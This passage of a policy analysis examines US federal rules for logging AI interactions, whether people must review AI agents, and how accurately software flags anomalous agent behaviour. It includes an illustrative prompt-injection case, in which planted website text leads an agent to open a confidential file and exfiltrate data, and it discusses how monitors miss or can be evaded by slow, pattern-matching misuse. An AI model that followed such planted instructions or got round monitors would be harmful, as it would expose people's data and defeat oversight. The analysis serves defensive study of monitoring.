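| 0, Ineffective | None | Below Level 1 | Below Level 1 | Below Level 1 |
| 1, Initial | 18 December 2026 | At least 50% | Under 50% | Retrievable for 6 months |
| 2, Intermediate | 16 February 2027 | At least 80% | 50–70% | Retrievable for 12 months |
| 3, Advanced | 6 July 2027 | At least 90% | At least 70% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 |
| 4, Optimal | None | At least 95% | At least 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |

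The percentages are less demanding than they look, because an agency measures coverage against its inventory. At Level 3, the inventory must include at least 90% of a system's assets, and 90% of those must have the required logs, so a system could reach Level 3 with logs from 81% of its assets. At Level 1, where the inventory needs to be only 70% complete, a system could qualify with logs from 35%. An agent that an employee builds inside an approved platform may not appear in the inventory as a separate asset.

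The retention column also conflicts with the memorandum's own baseline in Appendix B, which requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months. Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires only three. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, notes the mismatch and advises agencies to design for six months. Otherwise an agency could report reaching Level 3 on time while breaching the baseline.

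The difference would matter in a case like the earlier one, where a wrong answer in June traces back to a document query in March. An analyst with six months of searchable logs can look for the query immediately. If only three months are searchable, someone may first have to restore older entries from an archive without knowing which month they need.

Even six months can be too short to cover the time between the start of a breach and its discovery. Attackers began distributing the tampered SolarWinds software in spring 2020, and the breach was discovered that December. Under the new baseline, the earliest log entries would have been archived by then but still retrievable.

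Similarly, the last of the eleven activities calls for appropriate automated alerts for all the others, but a system can reach Level 3 with alerts that cover 70% of the baseline. Protection against tampering also comes at a later stage than it did in 2021, when M-21-31 required agencies to protect logs cryptographically at the basic tier. M-26-14 doesn't require regular hashing until Level 3.

OMB will measure progress by the percentage of systems at each level. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish those percentages, and there seems to be no public count of compliance yet. Outsiders may have to wait for an audit like GAO's to learn whether agencies did better with a more flexible standard than with the earlier one they failed to meet.

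### What CISA's guide adds on AI

CISA's guide appears to go further on AI than OMB's memorandum. Barmettler reports that, under the guide, agencies should log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and model lineage (where a model came from and how it has changed). The logs should contain enough context to distinguish expected behaviour from prompt manipulation or a bypass of the system's guardrails. These items cover much of the complete record described earlier, so the official policy of selective logging comes close to what supporters of full recording want.

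Barmettler writes for Swish, a contractor that sells assessments of agencies' readiness for M-26-14, so he has an interest in a long list of requirements. Two other summaries of the guide, by Edwards and Zorz, discuss AI only as a tool for handling or analysing logs. Both are short, so this doesn't contradict him. CISA's exact wording matters because an instruction to log prompts in every AI system would be very different from advice to consider it for the riskiest ones.

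The guide's legal weight is also uncertain. OMB says agencies "must adhere" to it, but also describes it as a source of guidance that gives them flexibility. OMB measures coverage by the logs that an agency's own plan requires. If the plan left out prompts and OMB and CISA did not object, the agency's systems could reach Level 4 without storing any prompts. What agencies record of AI interactions will therefore probably depend more on their plans than on the memorandum.

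CISA can change its guide without a new memorandum. It has to re-evaluate the guide at least once a year. After an update, agencies get 30 days to revise their plans and 120 days to reach Level 3 again. If the current wording on prompts turns out to be too vague or too broad, CISA could correct it fairly quickly.

The guide also limits how far agencies can save space by keeping AI summaries of sessions and discarding the originals. CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not the authoritative record, according to Zorz. It tells agencies to preserve the link between the original record and anything derived from it. A summary could help an analyst find the benefits session, but it might describe the hidden sentence as "claimant correspondence" and lose the evidence.

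### What the storage would come to

OMB gave no figures for the cost of logging, but the rough calculation below estimates how much data AI interactions might produce. All its inputs are illustrative assumptions.

If each of the 34 million interactions a day assumed earlier leaves 10 KB of text, or about 1,600 words, the logs would grow by 340 GB a day and reach about 61 TB over 180 days. That is not much for the whole federal government, since the text would fit on a few large hard drives, before backups and search indexes.

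Agents produce far more. A language model typically doesn't remember the previous call, so the agent's software sends the context again each time, including the instructions, the task, the documents and the earlier results. Suppose agencies run one million agent sessions a day, about three times as many as the earlier example assumed. If each session makes fifty calls and the log stores 400 KB of context with every call, the total is:

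1,000,000 × 50 × 400 KB = 20 TB a day

Over 180 days that comes to 3,600 TB, nearly sixty times as much as the ordinary interactions require. At this volume OMB's argument looks strong, especially if the agency keeps everything in a searchable system that charges by the gigabyte.

But most of those 20 TB are copies. The agent's instructions are the same on call 50 as they were on call 1, and so is the text of a bid it opened on call 3. The logging system can store each passage once and put only its hash fingerprint in the later entries. An investigator can then use the fingerprints to reassemble exactly what the model received at each step. If a session has 400 KB of repeated context and each call adds 10 KB of new text, the total becomes:

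1,000,000 × (400 KB + 50 × 10 KB) = 0.9 TB a day

This is less than a twentieth of the earlier figure. The table compares the options, including keeping only metadata (assumed to be 1 KB per interaction or call).

| What the agencies store | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 34 million ordinary interactions | 0.34 TB | 61 TB |
| Text of one million agent sessions, with the context repeated in every call | 20 TB | 3,600 TB |
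| Text of the same agent sessions, with repeated context stored once | 0.9 TB | 162 TB |
| Metadata only, for the ordinary interactions and the agents' calls | 0.08 TB | 15 TB |

If the agency stores each passage of context only once, losing or damaging that copy leaves the same gap in the record of every session that used it. The method must also preserve the text exactly. Zorz reports CISA's warning that evidence can suffer when the only lasting copy of an event is one that software processed before storage.

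The figures also show that selecting by risk may not save much space. An agency would probably rate agents as riskier than ordinary chats and keep their sessions, but agents produce most of the data. Dropping the text of all 34 million ordinary interactions would save about 27% of the total if agencies stored repeated context once, and less than 2% if they stored it with every call. On these assumptions, storage is a weak reason to leave out the ordinary interactions. The work of searching the text and the danger of holding so much sensitive material are better reasons.

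Agencies could also keep the 15 TB of metadata searchable and move the text of the interactions to a cheaper archive, retrieving it when investigators need it. CISA encourages this kind of division, but it may not satisfy Appendix B, which requires all retained logs to be searchable for six months. Whether the text of a prompt counts as a log depends on how OMB and CISA read the agency's plan.

Another compromise is to record all the text but delete it after a short time unless somebody flags the session. Thirty days of text from both kinds of use would take about 37 TB, with repeated context stored once. Agencies tried something similar with packet capture, but breaches rarely came to light within the 72 hours the data was kept. More would come to light within thirty days, but the text of the March query would be gone by June.

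## Whether a person must review what AI systems do

Some federal officials want a person involved in everything an AI system does. Others would monitor the system with software, restrict what it can access, and have staff review mainly its results. Both groups gave their views in short conference remarks, so their positions are less precise than OMB's written rules.

### The case for keeping a person involved

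Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) took the firmest position at a conference on 21 October 2026, saying, "[The] human has always to be in the loop," and describing this as CBP's approach (MeriTalk, 2026). Melody Bell, then acting director of a business centre in the Energy Department's environmental clean-up programme, was equally firm in May. "We'll never take the human being out of the equation," she said, as quoted in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

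One of Phogat's reasons was accountability. Will reports that he compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for the consequences. The comparison supports holding agencies responsible for their AI systems, but it doesn't show that somebody must approve each step, since an agency can be responsible for an agent that nobody is watching. If an approver is named, investigators at least know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

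Agencies also have to explain their decisions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make those decisions harder to explain and defend. A benefits official who only clicks "approve" can't give her own reasons for a denial. She needs to have read the file and considered the AI system's recommendation, so the duty to explain supports human review only where the reviewer has time to do both.

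Phogat's concern that personal and law-enforcement information could leave CBP's networks is a better argument for prior approval. If an AI agent e-mails a witness's address to an outsider, a review the next morning cannot undo the disclosure. But blocking the agent from sending e-mail outside CBP would also protect the address.

Nick Marinos, who heads GAO's IT and cybersecurity work, said automated systems that rely on inaccurate or incomplete data could make flawed decisions that create new vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. His colleague Kevin Walsh told the October conference that the government lacks the oversight and ability to truly understand the technology. If Walsh is right, agencies need more human review but may not have enough people able to do it.

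### The case for monitoring and narrow permissions

Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department (USDA), speaking at the same conference as Phogat, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cutbacks had left USDA without the resources and contract support for it. He gave no figures for the cutbacks. He wanted the tools to do the work "and then report back to us".

Rojas attached several conditions. Agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". The agency must have analysed its networks, and it needs a very good risk management framework and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the internet. It should also monitor its networks and tools continuously under zero-trust principles, which means checking each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Without such safeguards, he said, today's models are not mature enough.

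People still have to meet these conditions by defining the agent's role, analysing the networks and adjusting the monitoring. But staff do most of this when they set up or change an agent, not each time it acts, which saves staff time. Rojas also said that the approach depended on better AI in vendors' tools and on thinking that agencies were still developing. An agency that doesn't meet his conditions can't cite him in support of removing its reviewers. A staff shortage explains why an agency would like to manage without reviewers, but it isn't evidence that monitoring protects the public as well as they do.

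Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several Transportation Department units, told the May conference where Bell also spoke that AI agents could take over low-risk tasks, such as sending carriers the first request for documents. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said. He pointed to one of those units, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which handles about 500,000 inspections a year, while there are around 7 million drivers. The agency believes many fraudulent carriers escape its checks.

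Saini's argument is stronger than Rojas's in one respect, because if inspectors can't reach most carriers, the alternative to an unsupervised agent may be no check at all. But the figures don't show how much of an inspection an agent could do, or how often it would make mistaken demands of honest carriers. Saini himself proposed handing only "benign decisions" to agents, and he accepted that the government must meet a standard of proof, explainability and transparency.

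### What officials mean by "in the loop"

FedScoop defines a human in the loop as a team member who controls whether an AI tool starts or stops an action. Not every official uses the term that way. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that all of the command's work was currently "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. Rojas proposed something close to a daily check-in as an alternative to a human in the loop.

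The command doesn't consider this arrangement permanent. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If that is typical, a reviewer who retraced all of the agent's work would use up most of the time saved.

Other remarks may be about jobs rather than review. "We are never going to replace humans," said Tiffany Swygert, an IT official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. An agency could keep every employee and still let its AI agents act without approval. Bell's promise is also ambiguous, since FedScoop doesn't report what she expected the human to do.

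An Australian government standard, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, has a separate term, "human-on-the-loop", for systems that run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. Felipe Fernandez's "kill switch" for agents fits this description. Phogat might accept this for some tasks, because "always in the loop" could mean that a person must approve every database search or only the final decision. Until officials specify which, it is hard to tell how far he and Rojas disagree.

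### Four forms of human involvement

A person can approve actions in advance, review flagged sessions, read a random sample of sessions, or receive periodic reports. The table compares the work each option would require at a hypothetical benefits office whose AI agent handles 1,000 sessions a day, with 50 tool calls in each. In this example, two calls per session have real consequences, such as sending an e-mail or changing a payment. Software flags 2% of sessions, and the office samples 1%.

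| Form of involvement | Items for staff to examine | Harm it can prevent | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of every call | 50,000 a day | Any action the approver recognises as wrong | Harm spread over steps that each look routine |
| Prior approval of consequential calls only | 2,000 a day | A wrong e-mail, payment or deletion | Files the agent has already opened |
| Review of flagged sessions | 20 a day | Further harm from a problem the software noticed | Anything the software did not flag |
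| Random sampling | 10 a day | Further harm from a fault that affects many sessions | Rare events |
| Periodic reports | One a week | Further harm from a slow decline in quality | Individual sessions, and whatever the report omits |

In the earlier example of the hidden instruction, a caseworker who had to approve the draft reply could have removed the home address of the person in case B if she noticed it, but the agent had already read that person's file. If the office had limited the agent to the claimant's own file, the agent could not have read case B or disclosed the address.

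Narrow permissions can stop actions that the agent never needs to take, but they would not stop it from giving the right claimant the wrong payment date, because answering claimants is its job. The office needs another check for actions that the agent must be able to take but may get wrong, and prior approval is the only one in the table that can catch the first mistake before it reaches a claimant.

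Random sampling has a different use. With a 1% sample, the office has only a 1% chance of reading any particular bad session. If the same fault affects n sessions, however, its chance of reading at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 sessions, this is about 95%. The office would probably find the fault, but perhaps only after hundreds of claimants had received a wrong answer. Sampling can also reveal errors that no rule was written to catch, which helps the office estimate how much its flagging software misses.

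Periodic reports take the least time, but their reliability depends on who writes them. Since planted text can make an agent conceal what it did, Rojas's tools would need to report from logs that the agent can't edit.

### What OMB requires for high-impact AI

The main government-wide rules on oversight are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB issued as M-25-21. OMB classes AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

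AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces OMB's list of fifteen categories of use that OMB presumes are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. The list includes decisions on benefits, screening for federal jobs, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking entry. Some of these uses are central to CBP's work, which may be one reason Phogat is stricter than an IT security lead at USDA.

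Where feasible, agencies must test high-impact AI and have people review it periodically to find harm to performance, security or people's rights. Their monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system or its context after deployment. They should also make the evaluation traceable where possible, which in practice requires suitable logs.

Agencies must train and assess the people who operate the system so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be periodic and specific to the system and its use. A general course on AI would therefore not be enough for a benefits officer who relies on a particular eligibility tool.

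OMB also requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", but not that a person approve every action. Agencies must provide a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when this is practicable and consistent with their existing practices. In a footnote, OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Waiting for human approval would be impracticable there, but the agency must still work out suitable oversight and accountability.

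People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An appeal can expose a wrong denial that no software flagged, but only if the person realises something is wrong and objects.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. To grant one, the officer must assess the risks of that particular system and find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

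The officer must recertify each waiver every year and can't delegate the responsibility. The agency must report a new or revoked waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where law and policy allow, publish a summary with the justification. OMB doesn't mention staff shortages as a ground for a waiver. An agency in the position Rojas described could argue that mandatory review would halt a critical service, but it would have to make that case for each system separately.

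### Uses outside the memorandum

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system, so it may exclude much of Army Cyber Command's work. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices, although OMB encourages them to. The memorandum also doesn't cover most basic and applied research, or software that only follows rules written by people. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices to them where practicable.

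Ordinary use that is not high-impact is probably the largest group outside the oversight rules. The contracting officer's request for a summary of three bids would normally fall in this group. Agencies have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact, because an official can document that a use in one of the fifteen categories doesn't meet the definition.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used that freedom in August 2026 when it advised agencies that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that the AI system's output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but OPM argues that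 the official's independent review supplies the justification for the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. He said an AI system's summary or recommendation may strongly influence who gets a job, even though the minimum practices won't apply. His objection matters because OPM's exemption depends on a careful human reviewer, yet for exempt uses agencies don't have to meet M-25-21's requirements to train that reviewer and monitor the results. A log of which application files the reviewer opened, and for how long, would at least help an auditor judge whether the review was independent.

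OMB doesn't appear to have amended M-25-21, but it has added related duties. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to give employees a way to report language-model outputs that violate its principles on unbiased AI. This gives agencies another way to get flags from people, but only for one kind of problem. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

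The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, still referred to M-25-21 when it revised its AI directive in September 2026. The new version requires human oversight only for high-impact uses of AI. The earlier one also required it for any significant or final agency decision, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The department still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits, but its chief AI officer can now waive even prohibitions where law and government-wide policy allow. Phogat's "always" is therefore stricter than his department's directive.

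### The joint guidance on agents

M-25-21 sets duties for each use of AI, while joint guidance from six cyber agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand addresses each action an agent takes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action.

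The agencies give resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need a human check. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that misread its task could also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

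Under this approach, the contracting officer's agent could search the shared drive and draft a note without interruption, but would need approval to send the bids to an outside address. The guidance suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agents built on the same model might make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

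The six agencies also recommend much of what Rojas wants, including minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and more autonomy for agents as operators gain experience. They acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. To address the weakness of self-reporting, they advise using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

But the guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The benefits office's agent reads claimants' private files, so on a strict reading the office shouldn't use it for that work, even with a caseworker approving every reply. The guidance is advisory, and federal agencies may accept more risk. In an August follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

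### The facts that would decide between the positions

Rojas's approach depends on how accurately software can flag harmful behaviour. If the software misses planted instructions, or raises so many false alarms that staff stop reading them, continuous monitoring will add little to the protection that the agent's narrow permissions already provide. Accurate flags would weaken the case for having a person check everything, at least where the agency can reverse the damage.

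Phogat's approach depends on reviewers having the time and judgement to find mistakes. A reviewer who approves almost everything without reading it causes delay and puts a name on the record, but does little to improve safety. Saini's concern about human limits would then apply to the quality of the checks as well as their number.

Under either approach, even an accurate flag and a capable reviewer won't prevent a disclosure if the agent can send out the file before an analyst opens the alert. To prevent it, the agency would have to require approval beforehand, block the action automatically or keep the file out of the agent's reach.

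## Whether anomalous behaviour can be flagged accurately

Software can accurately flag harm that has a fixed pattern, such as a password in a prompt. It does much worse with rare behaviour that looks like ordinary work. At the volume of federal AI use, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless interactions would raise tens of thousands of false alarms a day. No agency appears to have published error rates for its AI monitoring, so the evidence comes from companies and research teams.

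### Four ways to flag one session

The earlier example of the contracting officer's agent shows how the main methods differ. Suppose that at call 31 of its fifty-call session, the agent reads the bidder's website, which contains a hidden instruction. The instruction leads it to open the confidential file at call 32 and send data to an outside address at call 33.

A fixed rule might flag any agent that sends data to an address outside an approved list. This rule would catch call 33 unless the hidden instruction named a file-sharing service on the list. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run, but staff have to write and update them.

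Simple checks work best on text with a recognisable format. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check at Uber that searches prompts for passwords and other credentials before they reach a coding agent. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. The paper doesn't report how many credentials the check missed. It found that simple checks fail when spotting an attack requires understanding the tools and the context.

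Analysts may also need context to judge a flag that correctly matches a rule. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) mentions a controversy over CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. A rule against such uploads would have flagged them, but an analyst would have had to know about the exception to judge the flag.

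**Statistical baselines.** Suppose the contracting agent opens an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and today it opens 60. The z-score, which measures how many standard deviations today is from the average, is:

z = (60 − 20) / 5 = 8

Many analysts would treat anything above 3 as unusual, here more than 35 files. If the daily counts followed a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 0.13% of ordinary days. An agency would watch more than one measure, and with twenty unrelated measures, on the same assumption, about 2.7% of ordinary days would raise at least one flag. Real workloads have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

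The baseline would probably miss the session with the hidden instruction, because one extra file raises the count only from 20 to 21. A thief could also take 14 extra files a day without crossing the threshold, and would have 280 after 20 working days. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but raise more false alarms. For that reason, *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of agents, leaves users to choose the threshold.

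*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three baseline statistical methods on agent sessions and timed one at under a millisecond per session. However, two of the three did no better than flagging sessions at random. Averaging the steps of each session into one set of numbers had hidden unusual steps among the normal ones.

Models of action sequences can learn which tool calls usually follow which. The contracting agent normally goes from the bids to the contractor registry, then to past performance and the note. A jump from a bidder's website to a confidential file and then to an outside address would stand out.

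In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind and tested it on a procurement agent and a clinic agent. The detector learns the normal order of tool calls from past logs, then uses a language model to derive conditions for each step, such as which symptoms should lead to an orthopaedics referral. It needs each tool's inputs and outputs but not the user's prompt or the agent's reasoning. An agency could use it without logging prompts, although a tool's output may be just as sensitive.

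A sequence model can miss harmful behaviour when the agent's calls follow the usual order. If the hidden instruction told the agent to rank that bidder first, all fifty calls might look normal and only the note would be wrong. The model may also flag a harmless sequence of calls that was absent from its training data. Advani's small sequence model took 32 milliseconds per session on a graphics processor, so running costs need not be high.

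A **language model** can read the transcript of the whole session and score whether the agent's actions fit the officer's request. It could notice both the instruction on the website and that the confidential file has nothing to do with the bids. Only this method, of the four, might also catch the biased ranking, but it needs content logging. The model also reads any text an attacker has planted, and Li and colleagues list attempts to influence the detector among the risks.

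It is also the most expensive method. The commercial models Advani tested took 557 to 735 milliseconds per session. The system at Uber, which investigates suspicious sessions in more depth, took 18.5 seconds and cost 2.4 cents per test task. At that price, checking the 340,000 agent sessions a day assumed earlier would cost about $8,000 a day, and checking all 34 million interactions would cost about $816,000. Short chats should be cheaper to check, though, because the test tasks averaged 28.5 tool calls.

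### Why most flags would be false

The accuracy of a flag depends on how rare the harm is as well as on the quality of the detector. In this illustrative calculation, one in a million of the 34 million daily interactions is harmful, which makes 34 a day. The detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

True flags: 34 × 0.90 ≈ 31

False flags: 34,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 34,000

Precision: 31 / (31 + 34,000) ≈ 0.09%

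An analyst would have to examine about 1,100 flags to find one harmful interaction. Raising recall to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only three true flags to the 34,000 flags already raised.

A second filter helps far more. Suppose a slower, more careful check examines only the flagged interactions and keeps 1% of the false flags and 90% of the true ones.

| Illustrative stage | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Total recall |
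|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter | 31 | 34,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| After the second filter | 28 | 340 | 7.5% | 81% |

Analysts would now have fewer than 400 flags a day to review across the whole government, and about one in thirteen would be correct. But the system would miss six or seven of the 34 harmful interactions instead of three or four.

The calculation assumes that the two filters err independently, so that the second is as accurate on interactions the first has flagged as on ordinary traffic. This may not hold if both read the same text or use similar models with similar training. For example, both could wrongly flag a fraud investigator's session because it contains many Social Security numbers and discussion of forged documents. If the second filter passed 10% of the first's false flags, 3,400 would remain and precision would be 0.8%.

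Shared errors could raise total recall above 81%, because the harmful interactions that the first filter catches may be the obvious ones, which the second would also catch. Total recall still could not exceed the first filter's 90%.

The AI developer Anthropic checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in two stages. Anthropic says the incidents it wanted to prevent include one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code, and another in which an agent tried to alter the structure of a production database. The website gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's test results. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and both stages together 0.4%, so the second stage kept about 5% of the false flags. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and both stages together 17%. The second stage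 therefore kept about 89% of the true flags, close to the invented filter's 90%, but it removed a smaller share of the false ones than the invented filter did.

Those rates apply to single tool calls, and an agent makes many. If each harmless call independently had a 0.4% chance of being falsely flagged, about 18% of harmless fifty-call sessions would contain at least one false flag. That would be about 62,000 of the 340,000 sessions a day.

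*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) shows in real data how false alarms can outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for hidden text addressed to AI systems. Their classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32, a precision of 3%. Another 101 were instructions that projects had written for their own AI tools, in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The review also found 11 attacks that the classifier had labelled as something else.

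The researchers also filtered out items that matched known templates, which raised the share of genuine findings of all kinds from 17% to 43%. They reviewed every item that remained, but these figures don't show how many genuine findings the filter removed.

Precision rises quickly as the behaviour becomes more common. If one interaction in 10,000 broke a rule on personal data, the same two filters would leave about 2,750 true flags and 340 false ones, a precision of 89%. An agency using the same software for both could therefore have accurate flags for careless handling of data and very poor ones for espionage, a difference that a single accuracy figure for "anomalies" would hide.

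### What tests on agent logs have found

Four recent studies measured how well anomalies could be detected in logs or transcripts of agents. Researchers planted most of the anomalies by altering normal sessions or staging attacks. They can calculate recall because they know which anomalies they planted, but their choices also affect, perhaps unintentionally, how easy the anomalies are to find.

| Study | Data | Origin of the anomalies | Recall | False positives |
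|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, test set | 302 tasks modelled on company use | Planted | 67% | 0 of 260 harmless tasks |
| Li and colleagues, live use | More than 10,000 sessions a day at Uber | Mostly natural, with some staged by security staff | Not reported | 49% of alerts |
| Liu and colleagues, *TraceAegis* | Tool logs from a clinic agent and a procurement agent | Planted | 93–97% with the two best models | About 3–8% of normal sessions |
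| Advani, altered sessions | Sessions from two public datasets | Planted | 91% | About 5% of normal sessions |
| Advani, failure logs | 184 logs from systems of several agents | Natural | 92% | Not measurable, as there were no normal sessions |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *TrajAD* | 63,484 sessions, half of them anomalous | Planted | 82% | Not reported |

The percentages of normal sessions wrongly flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall.

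The Uber study is the most useful because it compares a planted test with live use of the same system. The detector raised no false flags on the test set. In live use, analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly attacks that Uber's security testers had staged.

The live figure is still far better than the 7.5% in the illustration. Most of the real problems were exposed credentials, which Li and colleagues say occur relatively often, while other attacks were extremely rare. Many of the false alerts came from long and complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. An AI agent that reads hundreds of pages of case files for a federal agency might also trigger false alerts.

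Nobody knows what the system missed in live use. On the test set, it caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions, the category closest to the case of the benefits agent that opened another claimant's file. It caught all nine attacks in two other categories. These samples are small, but the average recall of 67% could mislead an agency mainly worried about misuse of legitimate access.

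The test set was also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of sessions would have about a 7% chance of raising no false flags on 260 harmless tasks. At 340,000 sessions a day, a 1% rate would mean 3,400 false flags a day. Most of the researchers worked at Uber and were evaluating their own system.

*TraceAegis* comes closer to federal office work, with a procurement agent that takes a request, checks the category and budget, and submits a proposal. Language models found far fewer anomalies when they read the logs without the sequence model. One found 49% of the procurement anomalies alone and 93% with the sequence model. The combination also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers at a technology company had planted in one of the company's working systems. In one of these sequences, the agent wrote its report before running the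 check that the report was supposed to describe.

But the normal procurement sessions averaged only nine tool calls, and anomalies may be harder to flag in longer sessions. Advani's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for sessions of more than ten. He attributes the fall to his model compressing every session into a summary of the same size, so other designs may do better on sessions of fifty calls.

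*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into normal sessions and had a language model continue each session from the error. Small general-purpose models found between 28% and 70% of the anomalous sessions. A specially trained model of similar size found 82%, with a precision of 83%, but half the sessions in the test set were anomalous. If the 83% refers to the anomalous sessions, the model also flagged about one normal session in six, and its precision would fall to about 0.5% if only one session in a thousand were anomalous.

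A third of the planted errors were inefficiencies, such as repeating a step, which an analyst looking for data theft would not care about. But the study also tested whether the detector could point to the step that went wrong, which matters to an analyst with a fifty-call session to read. The trained model identified and described the right step in 54% of cases, and the general-purpose models did so in fewer than 10%.

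A detector's good result on one test is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Li and colleagues tested Meta's LlamaFirewall, a detector for prompt injection and other attacks. It caught 97% of the attacks in a public collection of prompt injections, but only 19% in their own, broader set. Their own detector also did better on the public collection, where it caught all 38 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 55 harmless tasks.

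Anthropic's two-stage check shows a similar gap. Anthropic's own miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate in the same kind of scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 253 actions in constructed scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service. The check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. This account is second-hand, and another Claude model did much of the labelling, with human verification.

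### Why baselines go out of date

A detector that works in March may fail by September because normal behaviour has changed. New tools cause the most obvious change. In an interview with MeriTalk, Brian Meyer of the security vendor Axonius said existing monitoring tools were largely built around human activity, while an agent can speed up a person's work by 10, 20 or even 50 times. If an officer who used to open 20 files a day starts using an agent and opens 200, her z-score will be 36, and she will trigger a flag every day until somebody resets the baseline.

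An agent's own baseline can change too. Meyer pointed out that an agent may start with one purpose and gain access to more systems as teams add to it. Each added connection produces tool calls that are new to the sequence model.

Model updates are harder to notice. After an update, the contracting agent might check each bid twice or look up all the bidders in one query, even though its instructions haven't changed. If a language model flags the sessions, updating it can also change which ones it flags. Li and colleagues keep the versions of their detector's models and prompts fixed, and rerun their tests before changing either. An agency that buys a hosted service may not control when the vendor updates the model, but it could rerun the tests afterwards.

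Seasonal work, such as the rush of bids before the fiscal year ends on 30 September, can also make normal behaviour look anomalous. The usual remedy is to compare activity with the previous September's, but an office that introduced an agent in January has no records of that agent from the previous September.

The software could update its baseline every day, which would reduce false flags after a legitimate change. But the patient thief could then get 34 files a day accepted as normal, and go on to take more. A person could approve each change to the baseline, but that would add to the staff's work and delay each update.

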